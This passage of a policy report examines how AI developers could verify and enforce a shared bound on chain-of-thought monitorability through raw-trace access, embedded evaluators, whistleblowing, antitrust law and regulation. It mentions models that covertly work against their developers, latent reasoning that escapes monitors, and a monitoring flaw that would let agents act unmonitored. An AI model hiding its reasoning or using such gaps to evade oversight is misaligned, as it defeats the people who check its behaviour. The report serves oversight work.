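A shared bound reassures developers only if each can check whether the others are keeping to it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* rates possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on whether an outsider could verify them without trusting the developer. Training pressure on the chain of thought gets 1, and details of a model's architecture get 3. Access to raw reasoning gets 5, but that rating applies only to the access itself. The share of harmful behaviour that a company's monitors catch, which is closer to what a minimum score would cover, gets 3.

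### What a released product reveals

| Bound | What an outsider would need to see | What the public product would show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum monitorability score | Raw reasoning, records of the model's actions, and test cases the outsider chose | Some misbehaviour visible in actions, but little about the reasoning |
| Depth limit | The architecture and how the company runs the model | A complete end to written reasoning, but not a few extra loops |
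| Ban on penalising the chain of thought | Training code, what each grader saw, and records of changes during training | Almost nothing |

Anyone can read the full reasoning of an open-weight model, but the leading closed models usually show users only summaries. Outsiders could still look for hints in the number of reasoning tokens used, which developers often report to customers. A sharp fall on the same tasks would suggest that a new model writes less reasoning. This would have been a useful clue with Astra, but outsiders can't tell from a token count whether the remaining text accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

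If a company switched completely to latent reasoning, approved outsiders would immediately see that they no longer had a chain of thought to inspect. If the model still wrote a chain of thought, they would have to test what it can do without one. The arithmetic experiment on LessWrong shows the limits of such tests, because it couldn't establish whether Astra's results came from hidden depth or greater intelligence.

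A breach of the training rule is the hardest to detect, because a chain of thought that training has cleaned up can look like the reasoning of a well-behaved model. A model's unusual control over its reasoning might be a sign of a breach, but it isn't proof. If OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra is right, Astra has such control without a breach. Outsiders also can't learn anything from the public product about models that a company uses only internally.

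### What developers report about themselves

Most of what the public knows about falling monitorability comes from the companies. OpenAI published Astra's poor results and Anthropic disclosed its own training accident, so self-reporting is more than public relations. But neither company had agreed to stop work if its results were bad. Under a binding agreement, an honest report could trigger a pause, so a developer with a borderline result would have a strong reason to choose easier cases or describe the result generously.

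Self-reports are more useful when they contain enough detail for someone to catch a mistake. *Transparency Disclosures* asks developers to identify important differences between the monitoring they tested and the monitoring they use in production. It also suggests reporting every quarter or with each release. Outsiders still can't reproduce the scores without the traces.

### Access to raw traces

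There is some precedent for sharing raw chains of thought. For METR's pilot assessment of frontier risks in February and March 2026, the participating developers gave METR access to internal models, including their raw chains of thought, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw traces to help establish the limits of a model's latent capabilities, if that is proportionate to the purpose of the assessment.

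With this kind of access, an evaluator can run new test cases, apply its own monitor and calculate the score itself. The result is strong evidence about the model it was given. The evaluator would also need to confirm that the company uses the same model at the same reasoning settings, and that nobody edited the traces before it received them. Tampering may be unlikely, but a check that rivals rely on has to allow for it. The evaluator could rerun a random sample on the company's own machines and compare the results.

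Reading traces at scale is difficult even for honest investigators with a cooperative company. The outside team that studied the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Scale is less of a problem when checking a minimum score, because a test has known answers and nobody has to search millions of runs for an unknown failure. It would matter a lot if the agreement also required evaluators to investigate real incidents.

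### Asking the staff

An outside verifier may be able to check a depth limit without seeing the design. Redwood Research suggests that it could be enough to interview employees and have a process for them to blow the whistle to the verifier.

Relying on employees to report violations suits a depth limit well, because engineers have to build a deeper model deliberately and a fair number of them will know about it. Suppose 20 engineers know that a model is over the limit, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 88 percent. If the company lets only four people know, that chance falls to about 34 percent. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues who own shares in the same company and fear the same managers don't decide independently.

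Interviews are much weaker evidence of compliance with the training rule. A whistleblower can reveal a deliberate breach, but if a grader is given the chain of thought by mistake, there may be nobody who knows about it.

The process also depends on employees being able to speak privately, and current arrangements differ a good deal on this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR's evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. OpenAI has a stricter rule for Apollo Research's assessors, who must involve the company before any substantive conversation if an employee whom it hasn't approved in advance contacts them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other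 employees, but an employee who wanted to report a breach quietly couldn't do so through such a request.

Employees may also fear being fired for talking to a verifier. thezvi writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an external safety collaboration. He doesn't claim to know whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from talking. A verification scheme would need written protection for employees who give the verifier information, including trade secrets relevant to the bound.

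### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Checking the training rule requires someone inside the company. Suppose a training programme uses 1,000 graders and five have mistakenly been given access to the chain of thought. An evaluator who inspects 100 graders at random has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. To have a 95 percent chance, the evaluator would need to inspect about 450. Searching all the grader settings with a program would be much better, but that requires access to the training code. Indirect pressure is even harder to detect. If a team kept adjusting its training until a monitor stopped raising flags, the evidence might be in internal messages and meeting notes.

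Embedded evaluators could in principle see all this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's, follow decisions about training and deployment, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which would include a shared bound if the company had agreed to one.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to this description. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, so under a shared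 bound, rivals would at least learn that the evaluator thought something important was missing.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

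Even METR, which has the most generous arrangement in the industry, can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, so it couldn't currently verify a depth limit directly. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment. A depth limit would make this information relevant by definition, so developers could write an exception for it into the agreement instead of arguing about each case.

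### Who counts as independent

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

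On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, make payment depend on its findings, or have other significant commercial business with it. Accenture seems to fail the last condition. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group built around Claude and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it.

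Faculty's technical work may still be good, but an evaluator of a shared bound has to convince the company's competitors as well as its customers. OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to slow down based on an evaluation by a firm whose business depends partly on Claude doing well.

This objection applies less to METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people have the expertise for this work, and many of them know one another, so some ties are probably unavoidable. Two evaluators with different funders and connections, working on the same data, would be harder to dismiss than either alone.

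### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI piloted embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its internal monitoring system. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. A model could do very well on a monitorability test and still use such a vulnerability to avoid detection, so an agreement would need evaluators to check the monitoring system in use as well as the model.

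OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. The company says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A rival wouldn't learn much from a check on these terms.

In September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, on terms that vary a lot. It says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access, depending on the evaluation, to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, model checkpoints and training data.

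| Assessor | Scope | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | OpenAI may request redactions and must attest to information from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the parties have not settled the scope of a further assessment of monitoring |
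| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training; about six weeks | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee has said, Apollo can report that too. These are real protections. But OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, Mother Jones reports, and it chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

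Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None has access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mikita Balesni, a lead author on the 2025 monitorability paper, said that in the week he left OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

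As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a shared bound, this is the biggest gap. The assessments could well reveal important faults in models and tests, but somebody would still have to decide whether the company had done what it committed to do.

### Would Apollo be testing a monitorability bound?

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is close to what an outcome bound is meant to ensure, and Apollo may be able to study it in unreleased models.

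It isn't a test of a bound, though, because no bound has been set. Apollo could conclude that the reasoning behind subversion is usually detectable without saying what recall is good enough, at what false-positive rate, or how the result compares with results for Anthropic's models. Apollo is also looking at subversion in particular, so it could find that the claim holds even if monitors miss subtler faults, such as biased advice.

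With some additions, Apollo's assessment could serve as a compliance check. Apollo would need a fixed monitor, a minimum recall chosen in advance and a mix of traces similar to that in real use, and other developers would have to accept the same test. Apollo would also have to repeat the test for later models, since results from a four-month project are weak evidence about a model that OpenAI trains the following spring. Apollo's work on training incentives may be just as useful. OpenAI has promised access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training, and an evaluator would need some of this material to check whether the company had put pressure on the chain of thought.

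### Developers testing each other

Rival developers have the skills to test a frontier model and no reason to be lenient. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's released models.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had later come close to a more formal agreement. The talks took place earlier that year and involved the companies' lawyers, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of the report. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface, without access to unreleased models, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

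It is unclear whether the companies completed the deal. AzerNEWS' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* says it was not known whether they had finalised it before OpenAI's security incidents, while Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes the negotiations as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because he relies on a podcast's summary of the coverage. Neither company appears to have confirmed his account.

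Even if the deal had gone through, it would have done little to verify a monitorability bound. The tests would have excluded internal models, and nothing in the reports suggests that the companies would have shown each other raw reasoning. The promise not to retain data would have protected trade secrets but made a disputed result hard to recheck. Rivals might find dangerous behaviour through such tests while learning almost nothing about each other's architecture or training.

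Ehsan adds that a written warning from a rival could make a company far more liable if it released the model anyway. A developer can avoid such a warning by declining to be tested. He also worries that two dominant companies could certify each other without making anyone much safer. For a shared bound, cross-testing would work best as an extra check on released models, with someone other than a competitor handling the secrets.

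### Why companies resist, and what might satisfy them

Companies have fairly good reasons not to show outsiders everything. Other developers could train their own models on raw reasoning traces and get some of the benefit of expensive research. Traces can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer, such as details useful to an attacker. Architecture can be even more sensitive, since a rival may gain a great deal from learning only the main idea of an efficient design. Anthropic says that sharing architectural information carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks", and Clubic reports that Anthropic is partly concerned that evaluators may also work for other AI companies.

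More convincing checks tend to expose more of a developer's information. For example, an evaluator would have to handle far more traces to estimate recall more precisely. Negotiators of nuclear arms treaties faced a similar problem. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

Redwood Research's idea of reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth would work a little like such a cover. From a figure of 1.8, for example, rivals could learn how much serial computation a design allows, but not how the company arranged its layers or trained them. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish their method of calculation and, if they use a trick that lowers their own figure, to apply it to the open-weight models too. An evaluator could reveal even less by confirming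 only that a model is under the cap. Someone outside the company would still have to be confident in the figure, and the interviews and whistleblowing could help with that.

The usual compromise for traces is to give access only to qualified outsiders and control how they work. In its summer pilot, OpenAI accompanied the researchers and gave them devices that stayed on the premises. Anthropic's embedded METR team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Under such conditions, an evaluator could read dangerous or valuable traces on site and publish only a score, its margin of error and any disagreement about redactions. Distilling a model from the traces would also be much harder under supervision than through an API.

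Even with these compromises, an outsider could not easily verify the training rule, because the evaluator has to search code and records that show how a company trains its models. The company has no simple ratio it could publish instead. Developers could accept a narrower check, where the evaluator confirms that no grader received the chain of thought and reports nothing else about the training. This check would miss most indirect pressure, but it would catch the kind of accident Anthropic had.

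Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for each of their policy options, and recommend that governments set up the infrastructure for it before they know which option they will need. Waiting until a bound is ready to sign would be unwise. After Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI took about two months to reach terms for a set of short pilots, and those terms still fell well short of what he had promised.

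## Competition law, penalties and developers who do not sign

Even if several developers trusted one another, agreed on a bound and let evaluators check it, they could be sued for the agreement, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. If the agreement survived in court, the developers would need a way to punish members that broke it, and a reason to keep to it while companies outside it were free to ignore the bound.

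### Automatic illegality and the weighing of effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Nearly every contract does so, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of agreements to slow AI development.

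Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal *per se*, or automatically, unless the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. A court won't ask whether the results were good. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think the choice between the two approaches would decide the outcome for a pacing agreement, because a safety justification is unlikely to save one that a court treats as a bare restriction on output.

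Safety doesn't automatically count in an agreement's favour under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that competition was driving them towards unreadable models would be making a rather similar argument, even if they were right.

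Developers defending a shared bound would do better to argue that it helps buyers. A company that uses an AI agent can't easily tell whether anyone could catch the agent misbehaving, and developers currently report monitorability in ways that customers can't compare. A common measure would let developers compete on monitorability. This is a good argument for a disclosure standard but a weaker one for a ban, because a ban takes a product off the market instead of telling buyers more about it.

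European competition law can allow competitors to agree on a shared technical specification but not on how good their products will be. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the technology existed. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

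The table roughly ranks possible agreements on monitorability. A court might well judge some of them differently, and its decision would depend heavily on the details.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for reporting monitorability | Design, training and release | Lowest |
| Common test, with no shared pass mark | Design, training and release | Low |
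| Shared minimum score | How to reach the score | Moderate, and higher if the score holds back capability |
| Cap on depth or ban on latent reasoning | Everything except that part of the design | High |
| Joint pause after a failure | Little, while the pause lasts | Highest |

Even disclosure carries some risk, because developers who privately told one another about their unreleased models could learn when rivals planned to launch and compete less hard as a result. They can reduce the risk by publishing the figures, or by sending the sensitive ones to an evaluator who reports only whether a model complies. Redwood Research's proposal for sharing facts about architecture is fairly safe in this respect, because each company would still set its own limits. If several companies chose the same depth limit, a plaintiff would have to show that they had agreed on it.

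### What the research law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended, protects some joint ventures in research, testing and production. These ventures are still subject to antitrust law, but courts have to judge them under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

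This law would suit a venture to develop monitorability tests. Developers could build a common monitor, run it on their models and pool the results, since the law covers testing and the exchange of research information. But it doesn't cover agreements that restrict a partner's other research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to stop misuse of proprietary information. A promise not to build models with latent reasoning is almost exactly such a restriction, so an agreement to avoid an architecture could still be unprotected even if the developers' joint research had shown it to be dangerous.

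A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards if they follow open procedures, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protection covers the organisation, not the companies that take part in it. A body open only to leading developers would probably not qualify, so AI companies that want a protected standards body will have to admit customers, smaller firms and perhaps critics.

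In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The steel companies argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel companies' conduct as protected lobbying. An industry body that voted to exclude looped transformers would be much safer legally if it could show that it had based its decision on the evidence and not on the interests of the members with the most to lose.

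Federal guidelines from 2000 gave collaborating competitors some further assurance, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF asks the agencies to restore the guidelines' main protections. It argues that, under the rule of reason, a collaboration is very unlikely to harm competition if its members have less than 20 percent of the market. The old guidelines also presumed that a research venture was lawful if at least three independent groups outside it could do closely comparable research.

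Restoring these protections would do little for a pact among the leading developers. Together they have far more than a fifth of the market, and if all of them joined, it would be hard to find three outside groups with similar models. A bound is most useful when it covers everyone at the frontier, but that is also when it receives the most scrutiny under competition law.

### The slowdown lawsuit

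On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

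The claim relies mainly on public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for coordination on the pace of AI. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

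The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to slow down together for the sake of safety. They don't object to a company slowing down for safety by itself, but that option doesn't help developers in an assurance game, who are afraid of acting alone.

The plaintiffs in the suit have to prove an agreement, and it isn't enough to show that rivals said similar things or acted in similar ways. Four executives who publicly approve of an idea haven't necessarily agreed to anything, especially when, according to the essay, some of the coordination would need government support. It may also be hard to calculate how much value a subscription lost because a better model arrived later than it might have.

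The case was still going on in November. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

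Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because defending it is expensive and any damages are tripled. The use of the July statement is particularly relevant to monitorability because several OpenAI employees publicly called for shared bounds or a joint commitment against neuralese when Astra came out. If those calls had led to matching limits, a plaintiff could have presented the posts as evidence of how the agreement began. A careful company lawyer would probably advise employees to stop writing such posts, and developers would then know less about one another's intentions.

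In November four nonprofit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They argue under the state's unfair competition law that the companies are endangering the public. If a court ordered all five to stop, they wouldn't need to agree among themselves, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Such a broad order seems unlikely, though, and would be a clumsy way to protect readable reasoning.

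### Amodei's request for a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that prompted the antitrust suit, sets out three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, the second is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step could include checkpoints of the kind Holland & Knight describe, where a model that showed a certain dangerous capability would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer went further. One of those tests could easily require a minimum monitorability score.

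Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request more broadly, as one that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A waiver for conversations might not protect the limits that developers then agreed on, and a shared bound would need that protection too.

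It is also unclear who could grant such a waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement with the government for national defence, and this might be stretched to cover AI safety. But the administration would have to support doing so, and President Trump responded to Amodei's proposal by calling fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

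OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before it began giving people more confidence in its safety. He is probably right about embedded evaluators and published results, since a company can arrange both alone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and think safety talks can be structured to work without one. An exemption could certainly be abused, because talks about the pace of training runs are also talks about when each company will have its next product. But developers can't ban an architecture just by structuring their talks well, because a ban requires them to agree to give something up, and that kind of agreement is suspect under competition law.

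*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved the emphasis from agreements between companies to legislation. It proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. None is specifically about monitorability, though a minimum score for it could fit under testing or pacing.

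If a law requires every developer to meet a minimum, they are obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. So asking Congress together may be the legally safest way for OpenAI and Anthropic to get a joint limit on latent reasoning. It may also be the slowest, while monitorability is falling with each release.

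In the second essay, Amodei also says that any federal law should be mainly a floor, so that states can go further, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. thezvi agrees with both points but complains that the proposals are too weak. He can't see how anyone would specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. A numerical bound would help, since it is harder to write vaguely about a detection rate of 0.70 when the law requires 0.85.

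### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a common agreement among American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four main commitments. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all this.

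None of these commitments mentions the chain of thought or sets a level of monitorability. But they refer repeatedly to monitoring and detection, and the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether both are "operating as intended". An auditor could hardly do that without asking how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. If a company intended its monitor to catch 90 percent of serious cases and it caught 60 percent, that would be a finding, but a company could also aim for a very low rate.

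The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Under it, the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, and developers could agree on a shared test at those meetings. The White House's involvement would make the meetings look less like a cartel, but its approval doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law.

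On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met with the companies and set deadlines, which CNA lists. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put in place controls that monitor alignment in critical areas. They committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

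The standards due in January are the best opportunity in any existing American arrangement to set a monitorability bound. A company could include a minimum recall for its monitors, the test conditions and what it will do if a model fails. But the word "internal" suggests that each company may write its own standards. Six different minimums could still be useful, particularly if the companies published them, but they wouldn't assure a developer that its rivals had accepted the same limit.

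The Accord also has no stated penalty. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. An evaluator inside an AI company can write an unfavourable report, but somebody else has to make the company act on it.

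The US government can impose a much heavier sanction than a fine. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available, Fortune (2026) reports. In principle it could use the same power against a model that nobody could monitor. But a developer can't plan around a power that officials use case by case, and the administration has kept some of its expectations private. In August the administration and several companies reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models, which the administration didn't publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules. Secrecy would especially damage a shared bound, because a limit can't reassure a developer that doesn't know whether its rivals are subject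 to it.

### The European code and state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists methods for making a model's reasoning transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure. It also calls for developers to give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable models on the market, where these exist. But it doesn't require a model to have a readable chain of thought, so a developer that had switched to latent reasoning would have none to hand over.

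The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign must set their own criteria for acceptable risk and report to the AI Office on each model. A developer could include a minimum monitorability score in those criteria, and the AI Office could then ask why a model had missed it.

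This makes the EU's system the most promising of the existing instruments. It has regular reports, an authority that reads them and penalties large enough to matter. It also applies to any company that offers a powerful enough model in the EU, including Chinese companies, so it could reach some developers that would never join an American pact. Its main weakness is that it is designed for models that companies put on the market, so a model that a developer uses only in the United States, to build its successors, could largely escape it. The AI Office would also have to turn company-specific criteria into a common minimum, which it hasn't done.

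In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report a critical safety incident if they catch a model using deception to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. The law doesn't mention the chain of thought, and it allows developers to release a model whose deception they would probably never catch.

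The duty to comply with the published framework is more useful. If a developer wrote a minimum score into its framework, falling below that score could violate state law. But the developer chooses what goes into the framework. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy, and he sees this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company could put its monitorability bound in the second document, where the law might not reach it. SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic, whose planned stock market listing could value it at about $1.4 trillion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

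A developer that advertised a minimum detection rate and secretly missed it would also risk action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive customers. A shared bound could affect lawsuits over accidents too. If most leading developers kept their monitors above an agreed recall, and a company below it lost control of an agent that damaged someone's systems, the victim could cite the standard as evidence of negligence. This is one reason Amodei's insistence on keeping liability matters. Liability would give an otherwise voluntary bound some force, though only after the damage was done and only if the damage was small enough for a court to compensate.

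### Reputation as a penalty

Without a regulator, developers would depend largely on reputation to enforce a bound. Amodei thinks reputation is stronger than people realise. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Monitorability suits this pressure because many of the researchers developers want to hire care about it and understand the results. thezvi likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they fit in.

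Astra is the best test so far, and the result is not very encouraging, since OpenAI released the model despite heavy criticism. Critics may still have had some influence, because a company that cared nothing for its reputation would probably not have limited the looping, as OpenAI reportedly did, or answered its critics within a day. But fear of criticism may not be enough to make a developer give up a flagship model, even if it leads the developer to use fewer loops.

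Reputational pressure also penalizes disclosure. The public knows how far Astra's monitorability fell because OpenAI measured it carefully and published the results. Another developer with an equally opaque model could avoid most of the criticism by testing or publishing less. If a bound relies on reputation, developers therefore also have to agree on disclosure, and treat a missing result at least as severely as a bad one. Clear numbers in the agreement would help, because journalists, customers and recruits can recognize a broken promise more easily than they can judge a system card.

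### How far behind the outsiders are

Any pact would leave some developers out, but the smaller ones might matter little if they are far enough behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. thezvi also thinks the American lead is large enough for developers to take reasonable precautions.

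The measured lead is shorter than that confidence might suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may have changed since. A pact limited to near-frontier models, using Redwood Research's six-month cutoff, would have narrowly excluded the average Chinese model but covered some of the better ones.

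There is little sign that developers outside the companies most likely to sign have abandoned readable reasoning. The best-known Chinese open-weight models write out their chains of thought and are still fairly shallow. But some Chinese developers have experimented with hidden depth. ByteDance researchers helped to build Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model, and Nanbeige4.2-3B also comes from a Chinese developer. Kimi-K3 is much larger, and Sheffield and colleagues found its design somewhat concerning. So the knowledge exists outside the likely signatories, though nobody there seems to have used it for a frontier model that reasons mainly in latent states.

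Developers outside a pact are easier to monitor if they publish their models' weights, because anyone can then calculate a model's depth and test its monitorability without permission. If a Chinese laboratory released a deep latent reasoner with open weights, the pact's members would know within days. They would know much less about a closed model from an American company that had refused to sign. But nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can fine-tune it in ways that make its reasoning harder to read.

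### Would a pact among the leaders hold?

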